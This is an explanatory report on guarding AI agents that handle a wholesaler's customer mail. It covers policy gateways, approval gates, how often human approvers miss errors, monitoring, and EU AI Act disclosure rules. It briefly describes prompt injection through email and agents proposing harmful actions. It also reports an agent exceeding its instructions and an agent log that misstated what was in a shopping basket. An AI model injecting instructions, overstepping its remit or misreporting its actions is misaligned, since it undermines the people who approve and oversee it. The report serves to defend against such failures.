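A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore send an email containing text that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The model may also propose a harmful action by mistake. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, concludes that companies should treat the model as an untrusted component. Ordinary software runs the mail tool, so a check where it does so works the same way whatever the model has read.

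AWS considers three alternatives to an outside check. Prompt instructions cannot guarantee that the model will follow them, as Kaptein and colleagues also point out. Checks written into each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit when scattered across many programs. Relying mainly on human approval removes much of the agent's autonomy and can tire the approvers. AWS is arguing for its own product, but its case for an outside check applies whichever product a company uses.

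On 3 March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product that places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway refuses every request that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides any permission. Suppose the wholesaler permits reminders under €500 and forbids mail to recently changed addresses. A €300 reminder to an address that changed last week matches both rules, so the gateway refuses it, whichever rule was written first.

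Such a rule is only as reliable as the data it checks. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may apply a bulk discount only for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login credential the model cannot alter, but the model itself supplies the quantity. Similarly, if the gate enforcing the wholesaler's €500 limit reads the amount from a field the model filled in, it may approve a reminder for €400 when the invoice is for €4,000. The gate should take the amount from the accounting software and check that the email states the same figure.

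Rules can also become looser by accident. AWS describes a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products, to which someone adds a condition limiting the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. AWS's analysis software translates both versions into mathematical formulas and reports that the new one is more permissive. It can also find rules that permit everything or can never apply. It cannot assess whether a limit such as €500 is sensible.

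To hold a request rather than just permit or refuse it, the gate must record whether someone has approved the message. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that depend on earlier events in the same session. They can require an approval before a transfer, stop an action after a set number of runs or keep a running total within a budget. The last kind could enforce the wholesaler's limit on total refunds, provided all the refunds fall within one session.

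A company must also decide what happens when the check itself fails. Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool use to an outside security service and wait for a decision. If the service does not respond within one second, the agent goes ahead by default, but administrators can block the request instead. Blocking is the better setting for outgoing mail, since a late reminder does little harm. The one-second limit also means the check has to be automatic, because no person could review a message that quickly. The service receives recent chat messages and the results of earlier tools, and Microsoft warns that the provider may process this data outside the customer's region. An EU company would have to examine this before connecting customer mail.

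### Which messages to hold

Approvers' time costs money, so a company needs a way to decide which messages are worth reviewing. A simple rule uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the message contains a harmful error.
- L is the loss if the error goes out.
- d is the chance that the approver catches the error.
- c is the cost of one review.

If the company sends the message without review, its expected loss is p × L. If it holds the message, the expected loss from errors that slip through is p × L × (1 − d), and it also pays c. Holding is therefore cheaper when:

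p × L × d > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes 40 seconds of an employee's time at €30 an hour, so c = €0.33. For replies to unusual complaints, p might be 0.02, L €500 and d 0.6. A review then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × €500 × 0.6 = €6, far more than its €0.33 cost, so the gate should hold the reply. For a routine order confirmation with p = 0.0005 and the same L and d, a review prevents only €0.15 of expected loss, so the gate should send the message.

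With these values of L, d and c, the break-even point is p = 0.0011, or about one error in 900 messages. The wholesaler will find it hard to show that its agent is better than this, because it would need about 2,700 confirmations in a row without a harmful error to be 95% confident. Until then it can hold the messages, or release them and check a large random sample.

d is also uncertain, because approvers' performance varies with the task and the workload. It can be close to zero if the error is not visible on the screen, as with the fraudster's changed address. The formula then favours sending, because a review that is unlikely to catch the error wastes money. But the formula compares only sending and holding, and telephoning the customer or blocking the message may be better than either.

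Because L is an average, it can hide a rare but very large loss. If 999 out of 1,000 errors cost €300 each and the last costs €200,000, L is only about €500. The wholesaler should therefore have fixed rules for messages that could do exceptional damage, such as a file containing many customers' data, regardless of the formula's result. L should also include harm to the recipient. Otherwise, a wrongful demand that frightens a sole trader but costs the wholesaler nothing would count as harmless.

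In practice, companies usually sort messages by type. Zoho, a maker of business software, suggests that a person approve non-standard messages to established contacts. For new contacts, bulk mail and messages involving commitments or legal exposure, it recommends senior review or having a person take over. These categories serve as proxies for a higher p or L. Vonk notes that a monetary threshold is a trade-off between harm and convenience, but that it can look like a fact once it is in a settings file. Writing down the four quantities at least shows how the threshold was chosen.

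### Promises and prices

Statements about refunds, discounts and prices deserve special treatment because the company may have to pay for them. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within that period. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

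Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check one part of a website against another.

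Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02, a little over €550 at the time.

The decision does not bind courts in the EU, and a court might expect a business customer to check more carefully than a bereaved traveller. The tribunal also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never produced the terms it relied on. The reasoning is still a good guide to the risk, because it depends on whose website the statement appeared on, not on how the chatbot worked.

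The wholesaler therefore still needs to check what its agent promises, even if customers get a link to its terms and conditions. In the shared mailbox, the gate can hold any reply that offers a refund or quotes a price that differs from the price list. A live chat leaves no time for this, so the software could take statements about refunds only from text that staff have already approved, and pass other refund questions to an employee. Such a check also matters because the agent is likely to repeat a wrong answer about policy, and if it gives that answer to 100 customers, the total loss is no longer a small claim.

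### Approval features in current products

The work of Microsoft's Sales Order Agent closely resembles the wholesaler's shared-mailbox job. The agent reads customers' emails, prepares quotes and turns accepted quotes into orders. According to Microsoft's overview of a preview version, users review and approve all outgoing messages. Even a simple order needs four confirmations: of the customer's request, the email with the quote, the customer's acceptance and the order confirmation. At €0.33 each, these would cost €1.32 in staff time per order. The agent also works only with quotes and orders belonging to the customer who wrote in. Even before anyone reviews a message, this reduces the risk of disclosing another customer's prices.

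Two of the four confirmations concern incoming mail. Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent* explains that staff review all incoming mail by default, though a company can change this separately for registered and unregistered senders. According to the guide, when a company runs out of the credits that pay for the agent, the agent stops processing new emails but still sends replies it has already prepared. An emergency stop at the wholesaler should therefore also stop queued outgoing messages.

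General platforms attach approval to tools. In Creatio, an administrator selects the tools that need approval and decides who gives it. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* says that, by default, the user chatting with the agent has five minutes to respond, after which the request goes to a designated approver, who has 60 minutes. If nobody answers, the agent receives a refusal, which is a safe way to fail. However, a new policy starts in "Observe" mode, which Creatio recommends for testing. This mode logs tool use without blocking it, so a company that forgets to switch to "Enforce" has no gate.

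Approval may also depend on where the agent runs. Glean pauses tools that create or change data in other systems, but its *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* limits the feature to interactive sessions in the Glean web app and leaves behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams unchanged. Workato's confirmations need a user to be present. Its *User confirmation* states that the step does not run in an unattended process and recommends a different approval mechanism there. Both limits matter to the wholesaler because its agent usually starts work when an email arrives, not when an employee opens a chat.

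Microsoft (2026) describes a per-tool switch for Copilot Studio that pauses the agent before actions such as sending emails or processing payments, regardless of the agent's instructions. On 1 September, the switch was still in development, with general release planned for that month. A person can approve the action, deny it or approve it "for the session". The last option presumably lets the agent use the same tool again without another request, so it suits a series of similar record updates better than a series of emails to different customers.

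The word "approval" also covers some weaker arrangements. Zapier's *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* tells users to write a sentence asking the agent to wait for confirmation. This is easy to set up, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. Microsoft (2025) describes a Copilot Studio feature in which an agent sends reviewers a form and continues with the values they enter. A manager might approve a €200 refund this way without seeing the email that announces it. In another Copilot Studio feature, "AI approvals", an AI system can make the decision at an approval stage. Before relying on any of these products, a buyer should find out whether a person sees the final message and what happens if that person does not respond.

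### What a message gate misses

A gate on the mail tool controls email. An agent with other tools can reach or affect people outside the company in several other ways:

- A calendar invitation has a title and a description, and the calendar system sends it to the guests.
- A shared document can be open to a customer already, so that a new paragraph or comment reaches the customer without an email.
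- A web form, such as a complaint form on a supplier's website, delivers text to another company.
- A payment or refund usually has a reference field that the recipient can read.
- Another company's agent may pass on what it receives. The wholesaler's gate can check the message to that agent but not what the agent later tells someone else. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 products, all of them enterprise platforms, supported a common protocol for communication between agents.

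Some internal actions affect outsiders without any message being sent, like the mistaken note that could make a sole trader lose credit. If the agent wrongly merges two customer records, a delivery may go to the wrong restaurant. When the agent changes an order's status, the shop software may also send a standard notification, which the agent didn't write and which doesn't pass through the gate.

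These gaps result from defining the gate by channel. AWS states that its rules apply to all tool traffic routed through its gateway, so they do not cover a tool connected another way. Sure asks whether the controls intercept an action before it reaches a payment system, a company record or a customer channel, which is a broader test than whether the action is an email. Glean's category of tools that create or change data is similarly broad and would cover changes to the calendar, the shared document and the customer record.

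Sending every such action to an approver would take a lot of staff time, much of it spent on minor changes such as postcode corrections. The wholesaler can instead list each tool's possible effects on outsiders and apply the hold rule to actions as well as messages, with L as the loss from a wrong action. A postcode correction could then go through automatically, while a block on a customer's account would wait for a person. New tools should stay unavailable until someone has assessed them in this way.

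## How well human approvers catch errors

Before a company decides which messages to hold for approval, it needs a realistic estimate of d, the chance that an approver catches a harmful error. Many companies rely heavily on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers measure d by planting faults in AI drafts or agent actions and counting how many the reviewers stop. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the planted faults. The experiments used different tasks, but they also differed in what reviewers saw on the screen and how many items they had already approved, both of which a company can change.

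### Reviewing drafted messages

The experiment closest to the wholesaler's shared mailbox comes from medicine. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, researchers asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four replies contained serious errors, such as outdated vaccination advice or missed signs of a possible blood clot. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

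For these errors, d was therefore at most 0.35, even though the reviewers were experts. Some physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work because the exercise was a simulation. But more than one draft in five was faulty, and reviewers would have less reason to stay alert in a real mailbox with far fewer faults. The researchers suspect that the many correct drafts had already made the physicians less vigilant.

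In daily practice, clinicians are much choosier about AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three live pilots, clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. These figures show how often clinicians found a draft useful, not how often they noticed a wrong one. The pilots also used older models, and clinicians could ignore the draft and write their own reply. At an approval gate, by contrast, releasing the draft is the quickest way to clear it. In a fourth pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, so a company shouldn't assume that checking a draft is faster than writing one.

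Human checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers had good reason to look for errors because there were so many. Omissions were harder to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A payment reminder that leaves out last week's agreement to pay in instalments contains the same kind of error.

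### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the most data on approval because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check that uses a model to classify commands blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

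The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated check, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and an accounts clerk who knows the customers may do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

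In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were harmful. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

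There is more direct evidence that people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

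People supervise differently as they gain experience. According to unofficial notes on jc-aiwiki about another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. The figures don't show whether the experienced users stepped in at the right moments.

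*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. This adds to the doubts about using a low correction rate as grounds for giving an agent more autonomy.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the AI Act mentions it by name. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had identified a related problem in 1983. Operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, yet they must take over in the hardest cases.

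Automation bias affects even people who know about it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

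Expertise reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the system. An agent that handles its first weeks of mail well could build similar trust in an approver.

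A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. Similarly, an approver who sees a green tick beside the amount on a payment reminder could feel reassured and fail to ask whether the customer disputes the invoice.

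Advanced programmers in this experiment found 57% of the defects and beginners found 17%, though the groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests the wholesaler should choose approvers who know its customers and invoices, even if they have never used an agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For the wholesaler, this could mean having approvers write some replies to complaints themselves. Long-term skill loss among approvers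 of business mail is a plausible concern, but the experiments described here lasted hours at most, which is too short to test it.

### The cost of reading everything

In this example with invented figures, the wholesaler's agent writes 400 messages a day, and an approver spends 30 seconds on each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. If 2% of the messages are faulty, an approver who catches 60% of the faulty ones stops an average of 4.8 out of eight and releases the other 3.2.

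If the gate holds only the riskiest quarter of messages, and that quarter contains three quarters of the faults, the approver reads 100 messages, six of them faulty. The approver reads these more closely and catches 80% of the faults, or 4.8. The 1.2 missed faults and the two in messages that the gate did not hold again add up to 3.2.

| Arrangement | Messages read | Faults among them | Faults caught | Faulty messages sent |
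|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, catch 60% | 400 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Read the riskiest quarter, catch 80% | 100 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Read the riskiest quarter, still catch 60% | 100 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Read a random quarter, catch 80% | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The number of faulty messages sent is F × (1 − s × d), where F is the total number of faults and s is the share of them that the gate holds. In the first two rows, s × d is 0.6. The second arrangement takes less time than the first if the approver spends less than two minutes on each of the 100 messages.

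The last two rows show that more faults get out if the approver reads no more closely than before or the gate selects the wrong messages. The wholesaler can estimate s by having someone carefully check a random sample of the messages that the gate released automatically. It should do this for its own agent, because agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

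A catch rate of 60% for 400 messages is probably optimistic. If approvers caught only 35%, the physicians' best rate, 5.2 faulty messages would go out each day. Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts, and an approver who spends 30 seconds on each message would reach that number in 25 minutes. A shorter queue also contains a higher proportion of faults, 6% instead of 2%, which may help keep the approver alert. However, none of these experiments tested the same approvers with long and short queues, so the rise from 60% to 80% is an assumption the wholesaler would have to check.

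### What improves review

The best evidence concerns what the approver sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the right auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it has built the file from the full invoice data.

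| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

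Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of linking the steps is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw the linked screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, and half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than an approver would see at work.

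Taken at face value, these figures mean that the fullest screen raises d from 0.45 to 0.76 and takes 17 seconds longer than the simplest. At €30 an hour, the extra time costs €0.14, so it is worth spending when the expected loss from sending the message unread is more than about €0.46. That includes a reply to an unusual complaint with a 2% chance of a €500 loss, an expected loss of €10, but not a routine order confirmation with an expected loss of €0.25.

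A linked screen might also stop the fraudster who had a restaurant's email address changed, because the approver would see the recent change beside the reminder. But Hossain and colleagues found that the linked screen did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

The evidence approvers rely on has to come from the original records, because an agent's log can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered food through an agent. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

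A better display does not always help approvers make better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. An agent's reasons for a draft are therefore a weak substitute for facts the approver can check the draft against.

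Warnings about individual items look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, calculated from ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

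**Seeded errors.** A company can measure d by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in the queue. At the wholesaler, the gate might show a reminder with a wrong balance or another customer's invoice attached. The software must stop the planted message even if the approver releases it. The errors should resemble real ones, and the company needs enough of them to estimate d precisely. If an approver catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be from 36% to 81%. If the approver catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. Planting two per working day would produce 100 in ten weeks.

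Seeding may also keep approvers alert, if they soon learn what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 50% of hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, but the result suggests that the effect of occasional reminders fades quickly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the scores in performance reviews.

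Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reading finds more errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Correcting a draft should also take as little effort as releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

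An approver who notices an error must also be free to stop the message. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that companies tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should approve output they benefit from, and that companies should drop targets that reward volume. For example, a salesperson on commission should not be the only person checking the agent's discount offers. These arguments rest on experience and organisational theory, and the experiments on approval did not test them. They are still sensible, because an approver's skill is of little use if every rejection counts against a daily quota.

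### Approval compared with monitoring

Since approvers miss so much, a company might do better to let the agent act, then watch the results and undo mistakes. Fewer approval prompts would leave people more attention for the cases that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts from running commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can affect. The survey also found that the most common approval prompts gave the least information.

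Anthropic has largely accepted this argument for coding. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking the user for approval each time. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users.

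In an earlier test, the automated check itself missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In the missed cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A similar problem can arise in business mail, for example over whether a salesperson has promised a restaurant another month to pay. If the salesperson made the promise by telephone, the agent and the check may have no record of it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

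Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the error, and with email they may notice it too late. Suppose that after a price change the agent quotes the old price in eight of its 400 daily messages. An employee who reads a random 40 messages a day and recognises 80% of faults has about an even chance of finding the problem on the first day, and more than an 85% chance by the end of the third. By then, 24 customers have received the wrong price. Sampling limits how long a repeated error lasts, but it does little against a single disastrous message. A short delay before sending can help if an automatic check or an employee finds the error in that time.

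Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring software behind their linked screen and found that it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software could block actions directly, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. This is some evidence for putting automated checks before the human approver, who then sees fewer obvious faults and more cases that need judgement.

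The evidence for business mail is still indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments above compares approval with monitoring in a company's mailbox. These experiments give little support for having a person approve every routine action, and more for combining automated checks with careful approval of selected items. That supports the wholesaler's arrangement, in which the agent corrects postcodes alone but large refunds and unusual replies wait for an approver.

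## Telling people they are dealing with an agent

Under this arrangement, much of the wholesaler's mail goes out without anyone there reading it, and a restaurant owner who gets a payment reminder may well assume that a person in accounts wrote it. Article 50(1) of the AI Act is meant to prevent that misunderstanding by requiring providers to design systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission explains in its transparency guidelines that the purpose is to let people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too heavily and adjust their trust accordingly.

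### The four tests of Article 50(1)

The Commission derives four tests from the article, and the duty applies only to a system that meets all of them.

| Test | What meets it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Any system within the act's definition | A traditional out-of-office email; quick replies that follow fixed rules |
| Intended to interact | A system that can exchange information or actions with people in both directions, even if only once | A spam filter; a system that only collects data |
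| Directly | A system that itself writes to people or acts towards them, typically in real time or nearly so | An AI tool that helps an employee write to a customer |
| With natural persons | Contact with any human being, including professionals | Exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person |

The wholesaler's shared mailbox meets all four conditions. The Commission lists email among the possible channels, and a single question and answer is enough to count as an interaction. Payment reminders count even though the agent writes first, because an interaction can begin with AI content that prompts a person to respond.

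A payment reminder from a no-reply address is a harder case. The customer cannot write back, so there is no exchange of messages, but a demand for €1,240 calls for a response. The wholesaler would be unwise to rely on a no-reply address to avoid the duty to disclose. Correcting a postcode or matching an invoice to an order involves no exchange and needs no disclosure. The standard dispatch notice needs none either, because the shop software sends it by a fixed rule and is not an AI system.

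An approval gate matters mainly for the third test, which asks whether the interaction is direct. The interaction is no longer direct if an employee properly reviews a message and sends it while acting as the customer's main contact, but it remains direct if an employee merely could have reviewed it.

The wholesaler can still fall within the fourth test when it sells to businesses, because the Commission expressly includes natural persons who act for a legal entity, such as the bookkeeper who opens a reminder sent to a hotel chain. An order confirmation that goes straight into the chain's purchasing software falls outside the duty if nobody is meant to read it. The wholesaler will often not know whether a message goes to a person or only to software.

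### What an agent should disclose

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines deals with agents. It covers any agent that can interact with the people instructing it, or with others, while it carries out a task such as managing correspondence or making a booking. The Commission expects the following from providers:

- The agent discloses that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission's reason is that people need to know where a message comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.
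- Disclosure also applies where several agents work together and some of them deal with people directly.
- Providers sometimes cannot reliably determine in advance whether an agent will deal directly with people. They should then build disclosure into the agent's architecture, and instruct the agent to identify itself in every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely.
- The agent identifies itself to the people instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps, such as authorisation, reporting and validation. This includes cases where it relies on the output of other AI systems and not on something a person supplied directly.

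Much of this goes beyond the statute. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The expectation that the agent also names its principal, the person or company it acts for, comes from the non-binding guidelines. A court could find that an email saying "I am an AI system" satisfies the article even if it names nobody. A national authority is more likely to start from the guidelines, and following them means adding only a few words for the wholesaler, which wants customers to know who is writing anyway.

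The principal's name matters more when the agent works for the other side. If an agent asks the wholesaler for a quote on six fryers, the salesperson needs to know whether it acts for a restaurant that can accept the offer or for a website that compares prices. The salesperson can't tell which from the word "AI" alone.

The guidelines do not specify whether the principal is the company or the employee who set the task. The company is the more sensible choice for business mail, because it has to honour a price or refund a payment. If the agent wrote from a salesperson's account, with the salesperson's signature, customers would think the salesperson had written the message.

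The rule on unpredictable contact matters for channels that a mail gate does not cover. When the agent fills in a complaint form on a carrier's website, the text may go to software or to a clerk. Contact with a person is reasonably likely, so the agent should state in the text field that it is an AI agent acting for the wholesaler. The same applies to calendar invitations and comments in shared documents.

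For the wholesaler's approvers, disclosure at key steps could be a line on the approval screen. It might read that the agent drafted the reminder, the balance comes from the accounting software, and another AI system summarised the customer's complaint. The approver would then know to check at least the summary against the customer's emails.

### Wording, placement and timing

The act does not prescribe a form of words. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people by the time of the first interaction at the latest. The Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from the surrounding information. It also assesses some common forms:

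| Form of disclosure | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| AI label at the top of an email written by an agent | A suitable example |
| Chatbot's opening message stating that it is based on AI | A suitable example |
| Voice assistant's spoken statement at the start of a call | A suitable example |
| Distinctive tone in a call | Useful as support, insufficient alone |
| Terms and conditions, a web address or documentation | Insufficient alone |
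| Hidden metadata or a watermark | Insufficient alone, though it may satisfy the separate marking duty |
| The word "assistant" | Too ambiguous alone |
| "Services on this website use AI" | Too general alone |
| "This system uses LLMs" | Names the technology without explaining what it means for the user |

The wholesaler could therefore begin each email with a line such as "An AI agent wrote and sent this message on behalf of [company name]." A signature like "Sophie, your digital assistant" beside a photograph of a smiling woman would probably fail, because it combines a vague term with a human-like image. A correct disclosure under the confidentiality notice at the bottom of the email could also fail, because people easily overlook text there.

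A single prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. But each person has their own first interaction, so one notice may not reach everyone in an email thread. For example, a head chef may receive a labelled reply and later add a colleague to the thread. The agent's next message is the colleague's first contact with it, and the earlier label may be far down the thread. The simplest solution is to label every message.

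The Commission also warns that people stop noticing constant disclosures, and it wants disclosure to be proportionate. One short line at the top of a routine email is a reasonable compromise. Some situations are likely to need periodic reminders or notices suited to the context, and the Commission's examples include complaints handling, financial advice and contact with vulnerable people. The wholesaler's shared mailbox receives complaints every week, and a long exchange about a broken oven calls for more care than an order confirmation.

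The provider must also ensure that the system discloses that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused. If a customer writes back "Thanks, and enjoy your holiday!", they have apparently not read the label, and the next reply should make clear in its text that they are writing to an AI agent.

A visible label is also easy to fake, because a fraudster can write "AI agent acting for" and add the wholesaler's name. The Commission suggests that agents prove their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, for example with electronic attestations stored in the EU's digital identity wallets. These attestations could confirm both the agent's identity and its authority to act. Until customers' software can check them, customers can rely on the label only if the sender is honest.

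### When the AI is obvious

Article 50(1) does not apply where it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI system. This standard is based on the average consumer in EU consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the intended audience, and then assess whether an average member of that group would recognise in the circumstances that they are dealing with an AI system. The provider must also be able to demonstrate the result. A second exception, for systems that the law authorises for dealing with crime, has no bearing on business mail.

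The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because someone can know about chatbots and still fail to recognise one. The exception is harder to justify for systems that imitate human writing more closely.

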